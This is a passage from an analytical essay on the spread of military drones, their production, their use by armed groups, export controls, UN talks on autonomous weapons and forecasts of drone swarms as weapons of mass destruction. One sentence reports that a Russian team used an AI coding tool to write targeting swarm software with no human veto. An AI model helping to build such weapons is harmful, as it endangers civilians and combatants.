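Estimates of how many drones Ukraine uses differ even more. Noah Smith writes in Asia Times that Ukraine uses around 60,000 FPV drones a day, or about 22 million a year, which is more than twice what Zelensky says the country makes. The Hoover Institution's estimate of 9,000 a day, or 3.3 million a year, fits the production figures much better.

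Very few of these drones can reach a Russian refinery. In August Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day and planned to increase that to 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, they would make up about 1 per cent of an annual output of 10 million drones.

Figures for other countries are older and rougher. Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters in November 2025 that Russia and Ukraine each made about four million a year, and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year and hoped to buy at least a million over the next two or three years.

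| Country | Year | Drones | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 2022 | About 5,000 | Output of seven companies |
| Ukraine | 2025 | 4–5 million | Output, mostly FPV drones |
| Ukraine | 2026 | 10 million | Annual rate or target |
| Russia | 2024 | Over 1.5 million | Deliveries to its forces |
| Russia | 2025 | About 4 million | American estimate of output |
| China | 2025 | Over 8 million | American estimate of what it could make |
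| United States | 2025 | About 50,000 | Army purchases only |

Ten million drones at $500 each would cost $5 billion, less than half the price of the newest American aircraft carrier. Many middle-sized countries could afford that. They would find it harder to get the parts and to train enough pilots.

### Parts from China

Smith argues that drones favour China because they need lithium-ion batteries and rare-earth magnets for their electric motors, and China makes almost all of both. Chinese factories produce about nine-tenths of the world's supply of these magnets and more than three-quarters of the batteries, so the claim is slightly exaggerated for batteries, which South Korean and Japanese companies also make. Smith also points out that China's electric-car and electronics industries keep these factories busy in peacetime. A country whose army was the only large customer for drone parts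 would struggle to keep similar factories open.

Azhnyuk says that China could make four billion FPV drones a year, a thousand times Ukraine's 2025 output, but this is very unlikely. At $500 each, the drones would cost $2 trillion, roughly a tenth of China's economy, and they would need 16 billion motors. Four billion is also about 500 times the capacity that Driscoll described. But China doesn't need nearly that many. Forty million a year would be ten times Ukraine's 2025 output and would cost $20 billion at the same price.

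Making the most drones is also not enough to win a war far from home. Azhnyuk imagines freight ships arriving off Taiwan or California with millions of drones that can fly 200 to 300 kilometres. The ships would have to get there without anyone noticing or sinking them, and the Taiwan war games suggest that distance makes many cheap drones much less useful.

China can also hurt other countries by refusing to sell them parts. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone for several months. A similar cut-off during a war could stop drone production in countries without large stocks of parts.

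This power may decline as customers find other suppliers. Molloy describes Ukrainian manufacturers replacing Chinese drones and parts with their own, including the Shmavik, a substitute for the DJI Mavic. But a drone assembled in Ukraine can still contain Chinese battery cells or magnets, so the number of drones a country assembles is a poor measure of its independence.

China leads in drone manufacturing but does not control every part of the market. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) argued that China was responsible for the worldwide spread of drone warfare. *Armed Drone Proliferation* (Drone Wars, 2025) reports that Turkey has since taken over much of the trade in large armed drones, while China's exports have declined. Turkey, a middle-sized power, gained influence in several wars by selling a drone that was good enough and fairly cheap.

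### What armed groups have gained

The number of armed groups that use drones has also risen quickly. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) reports that six non-state groups carried out drone attacks in 2018 and 91 in 2023. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts 469 groups that had used drones in attacks over five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025.

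Schwartz and colleagues argue that cheap drones make civil wars more likely and harder to end. A commercial drone costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, while a military helicopter costs several million, so rebels can get some air power without a rich sponsor. Foreign governments can intervene without risking their own soldiers. Once both sides have drones, neither can easily surprise the other or win quickly.

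Mali is probably the clearest recent case of drones helping the weaker side. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) traces how two rebel movements learned to use them. In September 2023 JNIM, the local al-Qaeda affiliate, dropped two bombs from a quadcopter, but neither went off. That year Ukrainians gave a separatist group a 30-day course, according to the group's spokesman. About ten months later, the group used exploding drones against Malian and Russian forces. In April 2026 the two movements attacked together, and the separatists said they had retaken the city of Kidal.

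Reuters probably goes too far in writing that insurgents in the region have robbed governments of their air superiority, because a quadcopter can hit a jet parked on an airfield but can't catch one in flight. Drone attacks there are also still few. JNIM and the separatists carried out 235 recorded drone attacks between 2023 and mid-November 2026, or about six a month, while the Hoover Institution estimates that Ukraine uses about six drones a minute. But a few attacks can matter a great deal when a government has only a handful of aircraft and fuel depots.

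In Myanmar, the resistance to the military government began using drones widely before the army did. The army then caught up, partly with drones from China. Arnold explains in *How Myanmar's war became the world's second biggest drone fight* that drones give China a deniable way to intervene. ACLED found that drones had helped decide battles and destroyed helicopters worth millions, and that both sides were coming to depend on them. The resistance still has a weapon it lacked in 2021, but it has lost much of its head start.

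When Sudan's civil war began, only the army had an air force. The rebel Rapid Support Forces then obtained Chinese-made drones from the United Arab Emirates, while the army got drones from Turkey, Iran, Russia and Egypt. Drones made the two sides more equal but also more dependent on foreign suppliers. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports that drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025. Drone deaths rose by 600 per cent from the previous year and attacks by 81 per cent, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people (7 ÷ 1.81 ≈ 3.9).

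Other rebel victories are harder to attribute to drones. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had been making its own drones since 2019, five years before it took Damascus, but the collapse of Assad's army probably mattered more. Schwartz and colleagues also credit Rwandan drones with helping the M23 movement capture Goma, in the eastern Congo, in early 2025. But M23 had briefly captured Goma in 2012 without them, and in 2025 it had thousands of Rwandan soldiers fighting alongside it.

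Researchers who study Africa disagree about who benefits from drones, partly because they study different kinds. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull studied large armed drones in Mali, Chad and Sudan, and found that these drones give one side a major strategic advantage only under conditions that rarely occur together. The web summary, Megatrends Afrika's *The Myth of the Gamechanger* (2025), lists the conditions as whether both sides have access to the technology, how they fight, and the terrain. A drone that works well against a convoy in open desert may be of little use against fighters who are in a town or beyond its range.

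Governments have bought most of the large drones. Nigeria has made 18 purchase deals, Algeria 15 and Ethiopia 12, according to data quoted in Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises*. But large drones need bases, maintenance and trained crews, and allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* concludes that they rarely bring victory. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, November 2026) judges that easier access to drones has given armed groups an advantage. Both findings can be true if large drones help governments a little and small ones help insurgents more, because insurgents have fewer valuable things to protect.

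### Horowitz's theory of how weapons spread

Long before he wrote about precise mass, Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends mainly on how much money it takes and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Expensive innovations favour rich states. Those that require a lot of reorganisation favour newcomers and flexible organisations, because successful older ones have more to give up.

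Nuclear weapons cost an enormous amount but required little reorganisation at first, since existing air forces could drop them. Horowitz thinks they therefore widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Many states that could have built a bomb chose to rely on an American alliance instead. The cost has fallen as nuclear knowledge has spread, which has allowed some poorer states to acquire the bomb, and even a crude one gives its owner a great deal of power.

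Carriers are expensive and hard to use. A navy has to learn to launch, recover and coordinate aircraft at sea, and then build a fleet around the carrier. Most countries never tried, and instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten other countries' carriers. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs very little but requires a lot from an organisation. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older groups such as the Provisional IRA, which already had methods that worked, did not.

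| Innovation | Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Who gains, by the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Low | Rich states, and a few poorer ones later |
| Carrier warfare | Very high | High | One or two leading navies |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | New or flexible groups |
| A few dozen small drones | Low | Low | Almost anyone, so nobody for long |
| An army built around drones | Moderate | High | States willing to reorganise, especially at war |

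The last two rows extend Horowitz's theory to drones, which were not among his cases. A small group can learn to use drones in a month, as the Malian separatists did. Fighting as Ukraine does takes much more organizational change. Molloy describes how Ukraine's army, which had no formal speciality for drone operators, created several and set up drone companies inside its brigades.

The theory therefore suggests that cheap drones will spread widely, but that the ability to use them in huge numbers will spread more slowly. It also suggests that the United States and China could be slow to adapt despite their wealth, because both have large, successful organisations built around ships and crewed aircraft.

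In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics object that Horowitz tested the theory by using the age of terrorist groups to measure their flexibility. The same problem would arise with drones. Ukraine's army was not especially new in 2022, and it changed quickly because the alternative was defeat. An old army at peace may be slow because it is old or because nothing is forcing it to hurry, and the two explanations have different implications for how it would perform after six months of fighting.

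### What the statistical studies found

Statistical studies could show whether drones change conflicts in general, but the existing ones mostly cover large drones before 2020. In *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied 18 countries that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019. One of their methods compares each country before and after it got drones, adjusting for changes that affected every country in the same year. They found significantly less terrorism in countries with armed drone programmes.

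This suggests that drones help governments against some armed groups, at least when those groups have no drones. But a government that buys drones may also hire more police or start a new offensive, and this kind of comparison can't fully separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the drones.

States that buy drones also differ from those that don't. In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) found that type of government and threats such as terrorism both affected which states sought armed drones between 1994 and 2019. If states that already expect trouble, or have certain kinds of government, are more likely to buy drones, the drones may have little to do with their later wars.

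The best-known academic judgement on drones in wars between states is a forecast rather than a statistical result. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016), written when fewer than a dozen states had armed drones, predicted that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" because air defences could shoot them down. That was a reasonable objection to large drones such as the Reaper, but it is much weaker against drones that cost $500, which Horowitz now considers far more important.

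The war in Ukraine accounts for about four-fifths of the drone strikes recorded worldwide since 2018, according to ASIS International, so a study of cheap drones that counted strikes would mostly describe that war. Counting owners instead would give JNIM's two failed bombs in 2023 the same weight as Ukraine's millions of drones. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) finds that drone attacks by non-state groups are also concentrated, with more than 90 per cent taking place in the Middle East and North Africa.

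Even basic counts vary by source. The Guardian reports that ACLED counted 149 drone attacks in Colombia in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 333. Molloy says more than 40 countries had armed drones in 2024 and 118 have them today. The number could hardly have tripled in two years, so the larger figure is probably based on a looser definition of an armed drone.

### Why drones are harder to control

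A government that wants to stop a nuclear programme can concentrate on fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Making that much requires a specialised plant, and inspectors can measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. The system has failed, most clearly when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, but even then its neighbours knew which sites to watch.

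Drones have no equivalent of fissile material. Their motors, cameras and batteries are consumer goods, and anyone can copy the software. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos describe an engineer with a Myanmar rebel group who builds drones in a cave, using a 3D printer, parts from Chinese commercial drones and advice from online chat rooms. An inspector who found the same equipment in a farmer's shed would have no reason to suspect a weapon.

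The main export agreement is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which a group of supplier states set up in 1987. Its strictest rules cover missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A typical Shahed carries about a tenth of that weight, and an FPV drone carries far less. China is not a member, and in September 2025 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules to sell large drones more easily.

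China strengthened its drone export controls in 2024, and Schwartz, Chin and Bartos hoped this might lead to a wider agreement on the drone trade. Chinese rules forbid selling civilian drones for military use, yet both armies in Ukraine have kept getting Chinese parts, often through middlemen. Even if controls tripled an FPV drone's price to $1,500, it would still cost less than half as much as the $4,000 artillery shell Azhnyuk compares it with. Controls are more promising for things that few companies make, such as small jet engines and satellite links, and they could slow the spread of better long-range drones.

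### The UN talks in November 2026

The UN talks concern autonomous weapons, not drones in general. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They instead asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members will decide after the drafting whether it should be legally binding.

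The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 members can block an agreement. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia said existing humanitarian law was enough. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Its worldwide count is 130 in favour and about a dozen against, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The opponents include some of the states most able to build such weapons.

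A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of today's drones, because human pilots choose their targets. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since a piloted drone and an autonomous one can differ only in their software, which a soldier could change after an inspection.

A ban can still have some effect without inspections if governments and soldiers come to see a weapon as unacceptable. Many countries destroyed their stocks of anti-personnel mines under the 1997 treaty banning them, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But five European countries near Russia decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared an invasion. Countries with similar fears would probably face the same pressure to leave a ban on autonomous drones, especially if they were short of pilots.

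### What a common weapon does to the ranking of powers

Whether a widely available weapon makes states more equal depends on how much of it each one gets. Suppose one state has 100 units of military strength and its neighbour has 10. If drones add 10 units to each, the stronger state goes from being 10 times as strong as its neighbour to 5.5 times as strong. If drones double the strength of both, it remains 10 times as strong. If the stronger state also has a much larger electronics industry, its advantage may grow.

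Civil wars in poor countries look more like the first case. A few hundred drones can transform a rebel group that had no air power, while a government with a small air force gains less and has more to lose. A long war between industrial states would be closer to the other two. Old designs stop working within months, so a state that can keep making new ones has an advantage that a large stockpile can't match. China is in the best position to do that, although its army has not fought a drone war and may use its drones badly at first.

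Drones can strengthen small states without moving them up the ranking of military powers, because a defender often needs only to inflict more losses than the invader will accept. Drones may also help small states act farther from home. In November 2026 Ukraine used naval drones to sink a Russian corvette in a Libyan port, and its trainers have helped Russia's enemies in Mali. But Ukraine had years of foreign aid and many engineers, so a poorer country that bought the same drones should not expect the same results.

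Countries probably have the most to lose if they have relied on a few expensive aircraft and ships and can't make drone parts or get them from a dependable ally. Several European states fit that description, though they are rich enough to change. The United States also depends on expensive weapons and Chinese parts, but its satellites, long-range aircraft and submarines still do things that cheap drones can't.

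Nuclear weapons raise a state's standing partly because only nine states have them. Drones confer no comparable status, since 469 armed groups have used them. An army would be at a severe disadvantage without drones, but having them may only let it keep up with its neighbours.

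## Forecasts: would full autonomy make drones weapons of mass destruction?

Most of the drones in these production figures need a pilot for every attack, so an army that buys a million of them also has to find people to fly them. If software could do the pilot's whole job, that limit would disappear. The most serious argument for ranking drones with nuclear weapons is a forecast of what would happen then, since nobody has yet fought that way on a large scale.

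### The scaling argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that autonomous weapons are dangerous because they are scalable. Killing a thousand times as many people with rifles or piloted drones takes roughly a thousand times as many attackers. If software finds the targets, a small group can launch as many weapons as it can afford. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst, argued in a 2020 study for the US Air Force that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction, because of the harm they could do and because they could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

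*Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a 2026 essay for a national security audience, adds that states may create such a weapon unintentionally. Jamming gives an advantage to drones that need no pilot, so each side makes its drones a little more autonomous to keep up.

The number of people hit in a short attack is roughly N × s × k, where N is the number of drones that attack, s is the share that succeed, and k is the number of people each successful drone hits. If a pilot can make two flights an hour, 1,000 pilots can make only 2,000 attacks an hour, however many drones they have. Without pilots, N depends on how many drones are ready. Even if autonomous drones succeeded only a third as often as piloted ones, they would hit ten times as many people if 30 times as many could attack.

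Pilots are less of a limit in a long war. Ten million half-hour flights take five million hours, or a year's work for 2,500 pilots flying 2,000 hours each. Real crews would need longer, because they also spend a lot of time travelling, waiting and hiding. Autonomy would therefore matter most in an attack that had to happen all at once. Schelling thought speed was also what distinguished nuclear weapons from other weapons.

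People also limit killing because they can refuse to take part. In Rwanda in 1994, at least half a million people were killed in about a hundred days, many of them by neighbours with machetes. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the killing. A government with enough autonomous weapons would need far fewer people to obey it.

### What software already does

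Software most clearly works on the final approach to a target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that its reporter watched, run by Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law. A pilot selected a moving car and let go of the controls, and the drone flew itself to it. The software takes over for the last 500 metres, and the company says dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone. In November 2025 a Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that without such help he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

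Azhnyuk, who sells drones, told NPR that AI can make one side "10,000 times more effective", but no measurement supports that figure. He also called his drones "just sort of calculators". In the mission he described to Noah Smith, the drone looks for people by itself. His staff say a human always selects the target, so the product units now use is less autonomous than that.

Software can also navigate without satellite positioning. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of a drone that an operator flies to the target area, where onboard software takes over. The software locates the drone by comparing roads and rivers in the camera's view with stored satellite images. American cruise missiles did something similar in the 1980s, but the computers that do it now are cheap consumer products.

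Coordination between drones is much less advanced. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a 2025 Wall Street Journal report of three Ukrainian drones that decided together when to strike. The Russian drones discussed below have flown in groups of about six. These groups are far smaller than the swarm of 10,000 that Kai-Fu Lee imagined. However, the scaling argument depends less on coordination than on target selection, because uncoordinated drones can still do a great deal of damage, even if several are wasted on the same target.

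### Who chose the target

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In April 2026, Zagorodnyuk still thought that autonomy "supplements human judgment more often than it replaces it", and that fully autonomous weapons often performed worse than people expected. Several later reports describe software choosing targets, but some are much better supported than others.

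The best independent analysis, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous attack drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took captured V2Us apart found a computer that could run the necessary software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. The drones also appeared to select targets independently and to use markings on one another to fly as a group. CSIS compared these findings with interviews with soldiers and Russian engineers' online discussions, but much of the technical evidence comes from Ukraine. CSIS describes the drones' autonomy as "functional independence at the tactical edge", which is well short of software running a battle.

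On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people had programmed it to fly to the station, where it selected its exact target, probably propane tanks, and then crashed into a wall. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas on such drones, and they say that unencrypted code on the onboard computer listed the kinds of object it would attack. Nvidia, an American company, confirmed from photographs that it had made the computer.

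Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the New York Times did not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people, though its reporters photographed the computers in two others. Nvidia could confirm what the computer was, but the account of what the software did comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Their account is plausible because a drone without an antenna can't receive orders. But people chose the petrol station, and the software decided only what to hit once the drone got there.

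Reports disagree about how autonomous Ukraine's Hornet drone attacks are. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article, says that in June the drones struck Russian supply routes around Mariupol "without human intervention". But in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer in the Azov corps, which developed these long-distance attacks, said an operator usually makes the final decision. He said the software could recognise and attack a target by itself, which lets a unit launch several drones at once, but the corps' policy is to leave the decision to a person. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* also describes the autonomy as partial.

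Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September, most of them with AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source quoted by Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. That is about 110 a day, or a little over 1 per cent of the 9,000 drones a day that the Hoover Institution estimates. "AI targeting" could mean that the software suggests a target and a person approves it. Eric Schmidt, who calls AI and drones the largest revolution in military history, founded the company that makes the Hornet, so he may have an interest in making that claim.

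Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten drones cut their radio links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, then found and killed Russian soldiers by themselves. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially says it does not use such weapons. The evidence is weakest for the earliest case, in Libya. The Straits Times says a UN panel found that a Turkish drone there had attacked retreating fighters without a human decision. The panel's 2021 report said the drones could attack without a data link, but did not establish that one had chosen and killed a person by itself.

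Governments have little reason to be open about this. Both sides say that a commander chooses from options the software presents, but Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, says it is "impossible to find out" how far this is true. She adds that commanders under pressure often do what the software suggests (*‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

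Zagorodnyuk's word "immature" still seems fair for the drones' performance, but they are already in use. A drone that hits a wall beside a petrol station is not a reliable weapon. Yet Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December, and cites an analyst who thinks Russia is using daylight attacks on Ukrainian cities to test and adjust the software. The Azov officer's account matters more for the scaling argument. If software can already do the operator's job, even imperfectly, then armies keep the operator because of policy and mistrust, and an army losing a war could abandon both very quickly.

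The computers and software are as hard to control as other drone parts. By CSIS's count, American companies supplied about 57 per cent of the processors in the AI-related parts recovered from Russian drones, despite sanctions. DroneXL (2026) reports that, according to the AI company Anthropic, a freelance Russian team used Anthropic's coding tool to write swarm software that picks targets, including people, with no human veto. Writing such software is much easier than making it work in combat, but a few years ago probably only a large defence company could even have tried.

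### Forecasts from people close to the war

In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly operate on one battlefield within the next few years. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. A senior Ukrainian official quoted in AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) expects the main change to come from joining many AI systems into one network, which would speed up an army's decisions. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, was more optimistic than most. In a February speech at the think tank Chatham House, he predicted that robots would reduce casualties by taking over the fighting.

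Ukrainian officials want allies to pay for this technology, so they have a reason to stress its promise and its dangers. Still, forecasts of autonomy have been fairly accurate. The 2015 open letter predicted such weapons within years rather than decades, and eleven years later they exist in some form. Forecasts of mass destruction are harder to judge, because mass destruction would depend on much more than software.

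### From a few drones to a city

Small drones run on batteries and usually stay in the air for less than an hour, so somebody has to bring them fairly close to their targets. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* agrees that energy is the main limitation of small drones but expects attackers to overcome it. Longer-range drones are larger and more expensive, and defenders can detect them before they arrive.

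Another difficulty is that software can't dependably tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy, or a real vehicle from a decoy, which is partly why armies still rely on pilots. The essay replies that this restrains only attackers who care whom they kill. The software might therefore be good enough for a massacre before it can be trusted at the front.

That is probably right about the software, but it narrows the list of likely users. An army gains little from killing civilians at random, and Pape's history of bombing suggests that this rarely makes a government give in. The remaining motives are terrorism, extermination and deterrence. Better software could also make drones more discriminating. Some experts told Kramer that weapons should be required to have AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb can't identify what it is about to hit. A weapon that reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians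 would fit Kallenborn's description less well, although it could help a government hunt down a particular group of people.

Scaling up also takes a lot of labor. If one autonomous drone in ten killed one person, matching the 70,000 or more deaths at Hiroshima would take at least 700,000 drones. Ukraine could make that many in less than a month at Zelensky's rate of 10 million a year, so a determined state could build them. But people would still have to store, move, prepare and launch them. If one person could get 100 ready in a day, launching them all within a day would take 7,000 people.

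Russell is right that this is far fewer than 700,000 pilots. But it is still a force the size of a large brigade, and foreign intelligence services would have a good chance of noticing it. Operation Spiderweb used far fewer drones and still took eighteen months to prepare. A terrorist group could carry out only a much smaller attack. It might kill hundreds of people and frighten millions, but it would not give the group the power of a nuclear state.

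The essay argues that cities would be very hard to defend, because they are too large to cover completely and buildings block the defenders' view. It also argues that the worst harm would come later, as the attack turned into a siege, with survivors afraid to go out and food and medical help unable to reach them.

Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian positions, is a partial test of this. Russian pilots have hunted civilians there with small drones since 2024. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry reported that these attacks had killed almost 150 people in and around the city in less than a year and injured hundreds more, and it called them crimes against humanity. Many residents fled, and those who stayed go out as little as they can, but supplies still arrive. This suggests that terrorising a city with drones is much easier than destroying it, though Kherson probably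 understates the danger from autonomous drones, which could attack in far greater numbers.

### Whether the threat would deter

Even *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* calls autonomous drones "only marginally useful" for nuclear powers and does not predict that they would change the balance between them. It predicts that the drones would appeal mainly to weaker states that want a deterrent and can't get a nuclear one. It argues that they would suit this purpose because they could besiege one city without spreading harm beyond it, whereas a disease might spread.

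A threat that a government can control is easier to believe. Schelling argued that hurting an enemy is useful in bargaining only if the enemy can make it stop. An attacker could halt a drone siege after a day, but not a nuclear explosion. However, the victim could also use that day to shelter people, shoot down drones and bomb their launch sites, which a nuclear attack would leave no time to do.

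Deterrence also depends on both sides believing that the weapon works. A nuclear test largely settles that for decades. Nobody has demonstrated a drone attack that could paralyse a city, and defences change so quickly that even a successful demonstration would soon be out of date.

Drones without data links leave no operator logs or video feeds, so investigators would have more trouble proving who was responsible for an attack, according to Small Wars Journal. That is a concern for assassinations and small attacks. But a government can't deter anyone with a weapon it denies having, and an attack large enough to devastate a city would leave thousands of wrecked drones to examine.

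North Korea's artillery, which can reach Seoul, is perhaps the closest parallel. The United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear reactor in 1994, and fear of a war that would devastate Seoul was one reason it held back. So threatening a city with conventional weapons can deter an attack. But North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons at enormous cost, which suggests that its leaders did not think artillery was enough.

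Autonomy could also make wars more likely to start by accident. Small Wars Journal compares the danger to a "flash crash", a sudden market collapse caused by automated trading. If both sides let software respond to attacks, fighting could spread before any leader had decided on it. Nuclear weapons carry a similar risk, but leaders might take fewer precautions with drones if they thought of them as cheap and limited.

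### Chemical weapons

In 1948, a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include nuclear, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Fully autonomous swarms could meet that definition by matching chemical weapons, while remaining far less destructive than nuclear ones. Russell and Kallenborn could therefore be right to call them weapons of mass destruction, even if drones lack the strategic effects that people usually mean when they compare them with nuclear weapons.

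Chemical weapons have never protected their owners as nuclear weapons do. Iraq killed thousands of people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, so its enemies knew it had chemical weapons and would use them. An American-led coalition still attacked it in 1991. Syria built a large chemical arsenal partly to counter Israel's nuclear weapons, but Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, or more than 1,400 by some counts, the United States threatened air strikes and Syria agreed to give up its declared stockpile. Syria kept some chemical weapons and used them again, but the weapons made outside powers more likely to attack it.

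*Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* explains this by arguing that chemical weapons cause extreme fear but limited destruction, because they are hard to spread over a whole city. They therefore provoke severe retaliation without being destructive enough to deter it. According to the essay, drones would avoid this problem, but the evidence from Kherson suggests they might well share it.

Forecasts based on what a weapon could do in theory have also been poor guides to what terrorists achieve with it. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained chemists, released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack injured thousands of people but killed 13 or 14. Drones may be more dependable than gas, since the wind doesn't disperse them and masks don't protect against them. A group with the same resources might therefore kill more people with them.

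Nearly every country has joined the 1997 convention that bans chemical weapons, and its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023. Governments could give these weapons up partly because gas had become less useful against troops with masks and protective suits. They have been far less willing to give up nuclear weapons, and they are unlikely to give up drones, which their armies need every day. A rule against releasing autonomous drones among civilians seems more achievable than a ban on owning them, and the UN experts who start drafting in 2027 could propose such a rule.
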